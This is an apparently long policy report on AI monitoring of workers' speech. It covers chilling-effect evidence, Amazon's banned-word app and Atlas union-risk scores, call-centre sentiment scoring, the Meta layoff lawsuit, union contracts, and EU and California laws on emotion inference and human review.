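Social Science Space's *Measuring the Damage Surveillance Does to Democracy* (2016) describes an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, who tested whether reminders of government surveillance affect people's willingness to state an unpopular opinion. The 224 US adults who took part first answered questions about their politics, personality and internet use. A randomly chosen group then got a subtle reminder of this surveillance. Everyone saw an invented headline about US airstrikes on Islamic State in Iraq, and said how they thought most Americans felt about the airstrikes and whether they would give their own opinion publicly.

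The experiment compared the averages of two groups, so it can't show how many individuals would have spoken without the reminder. Social Science Space therefore goes too far in reporting that most of those who got the reminder were less willing to voice opinions that differed from the majority's. The effect was strongest among people who saw value in the government's monitoring of social media and almost absent among people who opposed it.

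If the same holds at work, an employer can't rule out a chilling effect by asking staff whether they approve of monitoring, because those who approve could be the ones who hold back most. But Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do about one headline, minutes after a reminder about surveillance. The experiment was also small, so it gives only a rough idea of differences between subgroups.

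Neither study's findings apply directly to the workplace. A government rarely punishes anyone for reading an encyclopedia, whereas a manager can easily cut a worker's bonus or give her worse shifts. Employers also know who wrote each message. Both differences suggest a stronger effect at work. But most employees were careful around the boss long before AI, so software may have less open talk left to suppress. The studies make it likely that awareness of surveillance can change lawful behaviour, but they don't show how large the effect is in call centres or hospitals.

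### Amazon's list of blocked words

Evidence that an employer tries to detect or block talk about organising shows that workers' fears can be reasonable, though it doesn't prove that workers fall silent. In April 2022, Klippenstein reported in *New Amazon Worker Chat App Would Ban Words Like “Union”* that Amazon was planning a staff messaging app that would block and flag posts containing certain words, citing internal documents.

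Amazon executives had discussed the chat app in November 2021 as a way for employees to praise each other in posts known as Shout-Outs. *The Banned Word List in Amazon’s Forthcoming Chat App for Workers* quotes *The Intercept*'s account, in which company officials warned of "the dark side of social media" and decided to monitor posts actively. According to Common Dreams (2022), the app would have blocked terms including "union", "grievance", "pay raise", "living wage", "ethics", "restrooms", "robots" and "fire". The reason given in an internal document was that free text might "generate negative sentiments" among people who read or received the posts.

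Amazon replied that it had not approved the programme and might never launch it. It also said it had no plans to screen many of the words in the report, and might screen only offensive or harassing ones. The reports therefore describe a proposal and do not show that Amazon blocked these words in a working app. The Intercept (2022) reported in June that Democratic members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Cori Bush, had written to Amazon demanding answers.

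The plan for Amazon's app used only speech as data. The app would have blocked some posts in real time, so colleagues would never have received them, and the author would presumably have noticed. Flags would have gone to whoever monitored the app for Amazon.

The chilling effect would be the posts a worker no longer attempted, perhaps in other channels too, once she knew that Amazon disliked the subject. A blocked post isn't itself a chilling effect, because she still tried to speak. Rules that block single words would also have stopped messages that have nothing to do with organising, such as thanking a colleague for putting out a fire or fixing the restrooms.

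### Amazon's scores for union risk

Amazon's more recent system, Atlas, gives each warehouse a score for the risk of union activity and other disruption. It became public through documents from 2024 in a legal dispute in British Columbia between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor. Breese (2026), in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, reports that scores run from 100 to 900, with lower scores meaning higher risk. Amazon sorts the warehouses into five tiers, and Tier 1 means that "future activity is imminent". Sixteen warehouses were in Tier 1, including two in the UK, near Coventry and in Sutton Coldfield.

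Rosenblum (2026) describes the data in more detail in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*. Only some of the data is speech, and only part of that speech takes place at work.

| Data that Atlas uses | Is it speech? |
|---|---|
| Posts on Amazon's internal staff board | Yes |
| Answers to the questions Amazon asks staff each day | Yes, though some answers may only be ratings |
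| Workers' feedback on managers | Yes |
| Posts on Reddit and other outside forums | Yes, but often outside work |
| Upvotes and other responses to comments | Reactions to speech |
| Signed union cards, protests and work stoppages | Mostly actions, which managers record |
| Delegations that bring demands to managers | Both |
| Injuries, training, staff turnover, local minimum wages and temperatures | No |

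The AI picks out phrases and common keywords in the workers' comments. Atlas listed bathroom breaks, rest breaks and temperature among the main concerns at LDJ5, a sorting centre on Staten Island, New York. According to a spreadsheet, "internal activists" were organising there, and the site was a rising risk. According to the same spreadsheet, the threat of union activity at four of the Tier 1 warehouses justified sending in a "rapid response" team.

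Atlas analyzes posts after people have written them, not in real time, and its scores go to managers rather than workers. Its analysis of the staff board is speech monitoring as this report defines it. Its analysis of Reddit posts that people write at home falls outside that definition, but may worry workers more because it reaches beyond work. An employee who leaves the company's board for Reddit is still subject to her employer's analysis.

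Amazon rejects this account. Its spokesperson told Breese that Atlas covers "site/building level activity only" and that the company doesn't track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership. Amazon says it uses Atlas to learn where staff need more support and to address the issues they raise. It also denies using Atlas to counter union activity, according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026).

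The scores do describe sites, which supports the first part of the reply. But Rosenblum quotes a passage about letting managers do a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion", which sounds narrower than a whole building. The denial about unions is harder to accept, because the documents describe Atlas as a way to evaluate "labour union targets" and threats. Jacobin's *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026) concludes from them that Amazon tracks workers' sentiment specifically to head off union drives. A company can also fix workers' problems in order to keep a union out, for example by repairing broken fans in a hot warehouse.

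If Atlas itself has a chilling effect, it probably began, or grew much stronger, when the documents came out in the autumn of 2026. Before then, workers couldn't hold back out of fear of a system they had never heard of, although they may have suspected something like it. Garfield Hylton, a GMB union member at the Coventry warehouse, had long known that Amazon tracked every scan, but not that it analysed posts for signs of dissent. He told Breese that employers shouldn't interfere in workers' choice to unionise.

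Even a small effect could change the result of a close union vote. In July 2024, GMB lost a recognition vote at Coventry by 28 votes out of about 2,600, so it would have had a majority if 15 people had switched sides. Nothing in the documents shows that monitoring changed anyone's vote.

Researchers could now repeat Penney's method with public Reddit posts by Amazon workers, counting posts about unions before and after the disclosure. A fall would suggest a chilling effect, but the news also gives people a reason to post about unions, which could hide the effect. Amazon could run a better test on its staff board, because it knows how many employees post there. The result would be useful to Amazon because if fear stops workers from posting complaints, a warehouse could look calmer to Atlas just as its staff become angrier.

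### How strong the sceptics' case is

Courts and scholars have doubted chilling effects for decades. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance and treated such fears as too speculative. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who helped develop the theory of chilling effects, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable" (quoted in Penney).

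One objection is that people get used to monitoring. Workers may watch their words for a week after it is announced and then forget about it. Penney cites several researchers who expect online chilling effects to be temporary for similar reasons. The objection is stronger against Stoycheff's experiment, which measured an effect within minutes, than against Penney's data, in which article views hadn't recovered after 14 months. However, the evidence that views kept declining depends on leaving out one article.

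Habit can hide a chilling effect at work. A nurse who has avoided a subject for two years may no longer feel afraid, because not mentioning it has become normal. New staff may copy her without knowing why. Workers also get regular reminders that they are monitored, such as a warning about a flagged message or a colleague's disciplinary hearing. Getting used to monitoring is therefore more likely to reduce workers' stress than to make them speak openly again.

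Sceptics also argue that people exaggerate how much they would change their behaviour. Someone who tells a survey that she would never discuss pay on a monitored chat may do it the next day without thinking. This is a serious weakness in any study that asks only about imagined situations, and a good reason not to treat Stoycheff's result as a forecast. But people can also understate how much they would change, as they may have done in the earlier survey on emotion inference, where few expected to behave differently. People don't always notice that they are holding back, and those most afraid of their employer may not admit it in a survey.

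The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can observe what people would have said. Penney quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove on the problem this creates for courts. If they accept people's own word that they held back, anyone can claim a chilling effect, but better evidence is often impossible to produce. The objection rules out precise estimates in many workplaces, but it doesn't justify treating the effect as zero, because one would expect the same lack of a record whether workers are content or afraid.

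Silence is easier to measure when someone can count the occasions for speaking. A hospital can audit patient records to find medication errors, including those that nobody reported. Suppose the audits find 100 errors a month both before and after the hospital starts to screen its chat, but staff report 60 of them before and 40 after. Staff would be reporting a smaller share of errors, but a manager who saw only the reports might think that care had improved. The hospital would have to include phone calls and incident forms in the count, in case staff had just stopped using chat to report errors. Northgate could similarly have researchers pose as customers who qualify for the cheaper plan and count how often workers mention it.

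A list experiment can make it safer for workers to admit that they avoid talking about pay or unions. Researchers give half the workers a list of four harmless things, such as skipping lunch, and ask how many they did in the past month. The other half get the same list plus a fifth item, "avoided mentioning a union in the work chat". Nobody has to say which items apply to them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.1, about 20 percent of workers avoided mentioning a union. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent. To learn how much of that is due to monitoring, the researchers would also need to survey similar workers whose employer doesn't screen their chat.

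## Power between employers and monitored workers

Priya can keep quiet about Northgate's cheapest plan, but she can't change the scorecard that made her wary of mentioning it. Employers had more power than individual workers long before AI, because a company can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the lost wages. Monitoring can widen or narrow that gap, depending on the answers to five questions, which anyone who can read the employer's policies and talk to its staff could check.

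| Question | The employer holds the power if | The worker has some power if |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | Only managers see transcripts and scores | She can open every record about her, including the audio |
| Who sets the criteria, and who can read them? | Managers or the vendor write them, and staff see only a total | Staff help to write them and can read the weights |
| Who can contest a score? | Nobody can, or the person who hears the appeal can't change the mark | Someone can listen to the call and correct the mark |
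| What can a score do? | It can cut her pay or count towards dismissal | It can lead only to coaching |
| Who can refuse? | Anyone who refuses loses the job | She can opt out and keep her job and pay |

A right to appeal is hard to use if workers can't check how they were scored. Suppose an employer tells a call handler that she averaged 71 last month, below the 80 she needs for a bonus, and invites her to appeal against any call the software got wrong. If she sees only the average, she doesn't know which of her 400 calls to appeal. If she sees the marks for each call but can't hear the audio, she can't tell her own mistakes from errors in the transcript. Published accounts of the scoring at Co-op Legal Services don't establish whether staff there can see the marks for each call or listen to the recordings.

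Refusing monitoring is hard for most workers. A worker who objects can leave, but if most call centres record everyone all the time, the next employer will probably do the same.

### Pay and appeals in UK call centres

Pannini and Benassi's research on UK telecoms and finance call centres provides evidence on most of these questions. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 workers at several call centres. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. For some findings, they don't specify whether the source is the survey or the interviews.

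| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| 81.3 percent of workers are under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis | Survey |
| Sentiment scores can affect up to 40 percent of variable pay | Interviews |
| Representatives suspect that the software may penalise some accents and disadvantage neurodiverse staff | Interviews |
| Feelings about the software are milder where workers can challenge scores and managers can correct them | Interviews |
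| Some workers' scores fell without explanation after the software arrived | Not specified |
| Employers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt AI | Not specified |

The 40 percent applies to variable pay, such as bonuses, rather than to the whole wage. If a worker earns a fixed £1,800 a month and up to £300 in variable pay, up to £120 a month could depend on her sentiment scores. That is £1,440 a year, or just under 6 percent of her total pay. Forty percent is the highest figure the representatives gave, so scores may affect pay much less at some sites.

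These scores come after the call, and workers can see when their scores drop but not why. The cause could be software errors, harder calls, worse work or a stricter standard. Suppose Northgate replaces its supervisors' marks with software that gives everyone 4 points less, and leaves the bonus target at 80. Everyone who used to average between 80 and 84 loses the bonus for doing the same work. This can happen even if no call is marked wrongly, so workers would need a say in the target, because appealing a single call wouldn't fix the problem.

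Managers and software developers typically told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the representatives doubted this and thought the software might also judge tone. Workers can't check this themselves, and their managers may not be able to either, since Pannini and Benassi found that many managers had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. In such workplaces, the vendor has some of the power that workers attribute to their boss.

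Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a call that scored badly, while at others a review is hard to get. Feelings are milder at sites where scores are easier to challenge, which suggests that workers value the chance to correct a mistake, perhaps even if they seldom use it. But this evidence comes from representatives at eight sites, who probably hear more from unhappy workers than from contented ones. Employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the milder feelings.

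Consulting representatives late limits what they can change. Before Northgate buys a product, they can ask for one that quotes the words that led to each mark, or oppose the purchase. Once Northgate has signed a three-year contract, they can mostly argue about how managers use the product's existing features.

Many workers don't know that they can object. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its members in UK telecoms and financial services in 2024. According to CWU's *T&FS*, 79.3 percent were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, and 95 percent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. The union campaigns on this issue, and the first figure combines two separate questions. Even so, if so few people ask how a system works, an employer that receives no appeals can't assume that its scores are right.

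### How data gets a second use

Workers also lose control when an employer collects their words for one purpose and later uses them for another. A company might record calls to settle billing disputes, keep the recordings because storage is cheap, and use software to transcribe them and link each one to a named worker. A manager could then ask new questions about old calls without collecting anything more.

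The biggest change is how little it costs an employer to search what workers have said. If Northgate has 100 workers who each take 400 calls a month, it collects 480,000 transcripts a year. Listening to all the calls, at six minutes each, would take 48,000 hours. If a language model can check a transcript for a penny, a manager could spend £4,800 to search the whole year's transcripts for signs that someone plans to leave. Workers who spoke freely when the recordings were used only for billing disputes can't change what they said.

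Employers sometimes promise to use staff comments only in aggregate. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, distinguishes monitoring from "listening", in which an employer tells staff what it collects, combines their answers and does not punish anyone for them. He gives the example of a company that tells staff it will look for common themes in the chat of a quarterly webinar.

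That distinction is useful, but it depends on what the employer does later. Granger also says that an employer can best predict who will perform well or leave by combining behavioural data, surveys and written comments. The company could use the webinar comments in such a prediction if it kept them with the writers' names. Deleting the names before storing the comments would protect staff better than a promise not to look, because a new manager can't reverse the deletion. Qualtrics sells tools for analysing what employees write, so it benefits if employers accept that they can use such tools without harming trust.

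### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, or roughly 10 percent of its workforce. In July, 26 current and former employees sued the company, alleging that it used AI systems to score and rank people for the layoffs and that this discriminated against people with disabilities or on protected leave. The employees are anonymous in the court papers.

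*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes allegations that Meta continuously collected data from work devices, including keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, browser history, messages and email. The complaint also names "second brain" agents, which are AI assistants trained on employees' own communications and documents, and dashboards that tracked how much staff used AI.

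Only part of this would be speech monitoring. The "second brain" agents come closest because they process what employees wrote, whereas mouse activity isn't speech and email counts are transactional data. If the allegation is true, a tool that learned from employees' messages was also used to help decide whether they kept their jobs. The results would have gone to the people planning the layoffs, and the scoring would have affected employees afterwards rather than during a conversation.

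According to Fortune (2026), the complaint argues that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave. Suppose a company averages each person's weekly activity over 26 weeks, and an employee scores 100 a week for 14 weeks before taking 12 weeks of parental leave. Her average is 1,400 divided by 26, or about 54, but it would be 100 if the company counted only the weeks she worked. This hypothetical example shows how a measure can penalise people for taking leave even if leave is not part of the formula.

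Meta denies that AI made the decisions. Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department, said in a court declaration that business leaders chose people using documented, neutral criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. According to Doan, no plaintiff lost a job because of leave or disability.

Both sides' accounts could be partly true. The complaint also alleges that AI tools helped with performance reviews, and past ratings were among the criteria Doan listed. If software influenced a rating, a manager who relied on that rating could have made the final decision herself and still been influenced by the software. The employees don't have the evidence to show whether this happened at Meta.

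Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to issue an emergency order pausing Meta's layoffs. The employees could not show how Meta had made its choices because they "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Black (2026), *'Wave of the Future'*. The judge also found that they had raised "serious questions", and that arbitration would need to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he treated four people on work visas separately because losing their immigration status could be a harm that money can't repair.

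At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order to preserve their jobs. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded the judge that they would probably succeed. He thought the claims were likely better suited to arbitration, where the employees can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. No later public ruling appears to have been made by early December, and nobody has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

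The employees had agreed to arbitration, a private process, as a condition of working at Meta. Companies say it is faster and cheaper than going to court, but it also stops workers from suing as a group and keeps the evidence confidential. In Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026), the lawyer Christine Webber says that someone who proved that a system discriminates would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Each of the 26 employees might therefore have to pay an expert to examine the same software, while Meta would need to learn how it works only once.

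If the complaint is right, Meta had a detailed record of what its employees typed, while the employees had no comparable record of how managers chose whom to dismiss.

### Data that leaves the employer

Companies other than the employer sometimes receive workers' data. Researchers at Northeastern University and several law schools examined nine workplace monitoring products, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. They signed up as an employer, set up accounts for workers, logged in as an employee and captured the data that the products' websites and apps sent to other companies.

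All nine products shared details that identified the worker, such as a name, email address and employer. The researchers counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Information about workers' online activity, such as their IP address or the pages they visited, went to 145 outside domains. The researchers say the products didn't clearly disclose this sharing, which in some cases may contradict their privacy policies.

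These products mostly track time, shifts and activity. The study doesn't show that call-scoring companies share transcripts, or that anyone sold what workers said. Some recipients provide ordinary services. Stripe, for example, processes payments. But a worker whose employer requires an app can't avoid the sharing by choosing a different app, and the employer may not know that the data is shared.

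Researchers could run a similar test on call-scoring software by making fake calls that contain unusual phrases and looking for those phrases in the data that leaves the app. The test would miss anything the vendor's servers passed on later. Because call scoring happens largely on servers, a clean result would be less reassuring than for an app that tracks shifts. A union or regulator would also need to see the vendor's contracts and inspect its systems.

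### When records protect workers

Complete records can also help workers. Suppose a customer complains that Priya promised to waive a cancellation fee. Without a recording, Northgate has to choose between her word and the customer's, and it may side with the customer to avoid losing the account. A recording could quickly show that she made no such promise. If a supervisor who dislikes a worker picks out three bad calls, the worker could point to hundreds of good ones.

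There is a serious argument that recordings can protect workers, because customers sometimes lie and supervisors have favourites. It applies most strongly to workers whom managers are least inclined to believe. But there is little direct evidence of how often recordings clear workers compared with how often managers use them against workers. The benefit also depends on several conditions.

The most important safeguard is that the worker can get the record herself. If only Northgate can open the recordings, they protect Priya only if her manager chooses to check them and share what he finds. She needs the audio as well as the transcript. If the software wrote "can" when she said "can't", the transcript would support the customer's false complaint, and she could use the audio to disprove it.

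She also needs the whole record, because a manager can mislead by selecting from it, even if each item is accurate. Suppose Priya makes a mistake on 1 percent of her 4,800 calls a year. A supervisor who checks five calls a month will probably find no more than one or two of her mistakes in a year. Software that checks every call could find 48. A list of 48 mistakes looks damning in a disciplinary meeting, even if her colleagues average 96. To show that she makes half as many mistakes as they do, she needs her other 4,752 calls and her colleagues' error rates, which Northgate could give her without names.

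If Northgate deletes recordings after 30 days and a complaint arrives after 45, Priya has no recording to use as evidence. Keeping everything for years would solve that problem but give managers more material to reuse. Northgate could compromise by deleting recordings after a few months unless the worker or a customer asks it to keep one, and by allowing access to older recordings only for disputes.

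Finally, even a perfect recording can't help a worker unless someone is willing to hear an appeal and act on it. In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published a report on workplace monitoring in California, based on the experiences of 25 workers. In *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), Víctor Sánchez, who leads one of the groups, says that some of these workers lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to speak to about it. The report calls for rights to see and correct data and to appeal against decisions. Its sample is too small to show how common such dismissals are.

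Much of the protection comes from recording alone. The audio of the disputed call would clear Priya even if Northgate had never scored it. AI can help her find the right call or compare a supervisor's marks with a second opinion on the same conversations. Neither use requires Northgate to score every call or base her pay on the scores. An employer that defends scoring by pointing to false complaints still has to explain why recording wouldn't be enough.

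### What unions can bargain for

A single worker can rarely get these conditions from an employer, but a union can make them part of a contract. A union can also collect evidence that no individual worker has. If 30 members with similar accents report lower scores after the software changes, the union has grounds to ask for a test, while each member alone might have assumed that her work had got worse.

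Unions negotiated limits on monitoring long before language models existed. Some contracts between the Communications Workers of America and US telephone companies reserve call monitoring mainly for training but allow discipline in serious cases, such as fraud or gross abuse of customers. These exceptions address an employer's reasonable objection that it can't ignore a recording of a worker threatening someone. They need careful wording, because the contract hardly limits a manager who can call any rude remark "abuse".

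The Teamsters union's national contract with the delivery company UPS sets a different kind of limit. UPS can't dismiss a driver solely because of location data unless the driver was dishonest. For other offences that could lead to dismissal, it has to confirm the data by direct observation or other evidence. A call-centre contract could apply the same approach to data about what employees say. Northgate would then have to confirm a failed identity check by listening to the call before it disciplined Priya.

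The demand for other evidence is important because a contract that says only that scores can't be the "sole" reason for dismissal lets a manager add a minor second reason, such as being late twice. Such a contract would also do little to protect pay, because a bonus formula can reduce a worker's pay every month without anyone starting a disciplinary case. A union that wants to protect pay has to negotiate the formula. In the earlier example, where scores decide £120 a month, the union could ask Northgate to cap that amount at £30, or to pay the full £120 until it has settled a worker's appeal.

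In Germany, works councils, elected bodies that represent staff, have a legal right to negotiate over technology that monitors employees. They have often used it to get agreements under which managers see results for a team rather than for each person. Managers can still see that a whole team misunderstands a cancellation rule, for example, but they can't rank the team's members. This works less well for small teams, where a manager may easily guess who made a mistake.

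The evidence on what such agreements achieve predates AI scoring. In *Disintegrating Democracy at Work* (2012), Virginia Doellgast compared call centres in the German and US telecoms industries. German works councils were more successful than US unions at limiting monitoring and winning workers more discretion over how they did their jobs. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one clause. However, her interviews and documents show how representatives used their rights to change managers' plans.

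Doellgast also found that companies moved call-centre work to subcontractors with weaker worker representation. Northgate could do the same. If it agreed to keep scores out of discipline for its own staff and then sent half its calls to an outside company, the workers there might handle the same customers but still be disciplined over their scores. To prevent this, the union would have to get Northgate to hold its contractors to the same limits.

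## Laws on monitoring and the requirement of human review

Workers without a union contract depend on the law to limit monitoring. None of the laws described here bans speech monitoring altogether, and financial regulators require some of it. The EU and California ban software that infers workers' emotions and require a person to check some decisions that software influences. The UK relies mainly on data-protection law. US federal law mostly concerns call recording and workers' right to organise.

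### The EU ban on emotion inference

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include this ban. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. An employer or vendor that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans by early 2026.

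The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data-protection law also requires that the data can confirm who someone is, but the AI Act does not. A voice recording can therefore supply biometric data under the Act even if nobody uses it to identify the speaker.

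The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The table applies that interpretation to speech monitoring.

| What the software analyses | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A worker's tone of voice, to infer anger | Yes |
| The rhythm of a worker's typing, to infer frustration | Yes |
| The words of a worker's typed message | No |
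| A plain transcript of a worker's call | Probably not |
| A worker's transcript and tone together | Yes |
| A worker's voice, to detect tiredness | No, because tiredness is a physical state |
| A customer's voice, to infer anger | No |

The EU ban on emotion recognition at work most clearly covers the analysis of voice tone. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions. For typed messages, whether the ban applies depends on what the software measures. Keystroke patterns count as biometric data, according to the law firm Freshfields, but *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists emotions inferred from written text among the examples outside the ban.

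Call transcripts are a harder case under the ban because they are made from a person's voice. The better argument is that the ban doesn't cover a plain transcript, since the model classifies the words without the pitch, pace or volume. A worker's lawyer could reply that the employer's system as a whole starts with a voice recording. That reply is stronger if the transcript also marks sighs, laughter or long pauses.

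The worker's lawyer could also point out that the ban, as the law firm Wiggin quotes it, covers AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly.

An employer can't use AI to label a worker "hostile" because of her tone of voice but probably can because of her words, since the ban doesn't cover text. Either label could be wrong and cost her the same bonus. There is still a case for the distinction, because a ban that covered text would affect a great deal of ordinary software, and people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices.

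Software infers an emotion if it labels a worker angry, but not if it only reports that she raised her voice. Employers can therefore keep measuring volume and interruptions, though a manager may infer anger from these measurements.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Under the guidelines, an employer can't use them to justify monitoring stress in general or using software to detect burnout. The guidelines do allow emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the results don't affect her assessment or promotion. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the results also can't go to the people responsible for human resources. A private cue that her voice sounds tense might therefore be legal. If the product also counts the cues for her supervisor, as Cogito's did at MetLife, the employer would find it hard to rely on the training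 exception.

### EU duties for software that evaluates workers

Call scoring that avoids the ban will still have to meet other requirements of the AI Act. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Vendors of such systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

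These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, reportedly to December 2027. Until then, an employer in the EU can score every transcript without meeting them. The postponement doesn't affect the ban on emotion inference or data-protection law.

People who work through online platforms have broader protection on paper. The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether it comes from voice or text. It also bars them from processing workers' private conversations and from predicting whether workers will join a union. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive doesn't protect ordinary call-centre employees, even if they do similar work.

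### A Hungarian bank's emotion analysis

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already limits speech monitoring whether or not the data is biometric. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) under the GDPR for how the bank analysed customer service calls.

The bank ran software on its call recordings after the calls ended. The software searched for keywords, estimated the speakers' emotional state and ranked the calls, so that staff could choose which unhappy customers to phone back. The bank also wanted to check call quality and make its agents more efficient. The results went to the bank's managers.

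The authority found that the bank told callers it recorded calls, but not that software would analyse their emotions, and gave them no effective way to object. The bank's own assessment had rated the processing high-risk but offered no adequate solution. The bank relied on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires an organisation to weigh its needs against the rights of the people affected, but the authority found that it hadn't properly weighed the interests of customers or employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

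The case shows that an employer can't assume emotion analysis is legal just because the AI Act doesn't ban it. The GDPR would also apply to sentiment scores from a transcript. But much of the decision concerned poor disclosure and a weak justification, so an employer that clearly told workers what it did and could show a real need might get a different result. Consent would rarely solve the problem, because European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer.

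### California's AB 1883

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that affect speech monitoring. One of them, AB 1883, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars public and private employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on using workers' biometric data to predict their emotional state. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), doesn't limit the ban to biometric data. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes tools that collect employees' communications, so the ban appears to cover software that infers emotions from a chat message or a transcript. This makes the Californian ban broader than the EU ban as the Commission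 interprets it.

The law doesn't define "emotional state". A scorecard item such as "said sorry for the delay" concerns only words and "felt frustrated with the customer" clearly concerns an emotion, but many real items, such as "showed empathy", fall somewhere between. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026), written by a lawyer who advises employers, suggests that employers ask call-monitoring vendors whether any feature scores employees' "sentiment" or "engagement", and turn off any that does.

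HR Dive compares Burger King's headset assistant with the tools that AB 1883 targets. Counting how often cashiers say "thank you" probably remains legal, because it doesn't involve inferring how anyone feels. The tone recognition the company is working on could be illegal in California if it labels a cashier bored or irritated.

Legislators removed much of the original bill. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) analysed in April would also have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity, such as organising. It would have restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk, and covered independent contractors as well as employees. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators later dropped all of this, along with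 workers' right to sue.

A coalition of business groups had objected to several of these provisions. It argued that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, and that employers have to store company messages even if staff use them to discuss protected activity. These were reasonable objections to a broad ban on "identifying" such activity, but legislators could have answered them by banning only its analysis. The coalition also wanted to keep tools that flag inappropriate behaviour in customer interactions. The final law allows these tools if they look for insults, for example, rather than anger.

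The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The text doesn't make clear how to count violations, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) notes that penalties could add up if each employee, use or incident counts as one. If Northgate had 100 workers in California who each took 400 calls a month, the maximum penalty for one month would be $50,000 counting by employee and $20 million counting by call.

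The law exempts some work on aircraft, defence and national security if the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal requirements. A separate clause on safety is less clear. The April version allowed safety tools only if they didn't infer emotions. The final text says the law doesn't prohibit tools used to ensure safety, without clearly repeating that condition. A trucking company might use this clause to defend software that detects panic in a driver's voice, but a call centre would struggle to describe an empathy score as a safety measure.

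### California's SB 947

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law's definition of such systems includes software whose scores or recommendations assist a human decision, so it covers call scoring.

If the employer relies primarily on the software's output to make a decision, a person has to corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision. The employee must get written notice that the employer relied primarily on the software and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can also ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

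The quality of the review depends on what counts as corroboration. The June draft required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score, or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. A manager could therefore corroborate a call's failing score by reading the same transcript. If the transcript has "can" where the worker said "can't", the manager will probably repeat the system's mistake.

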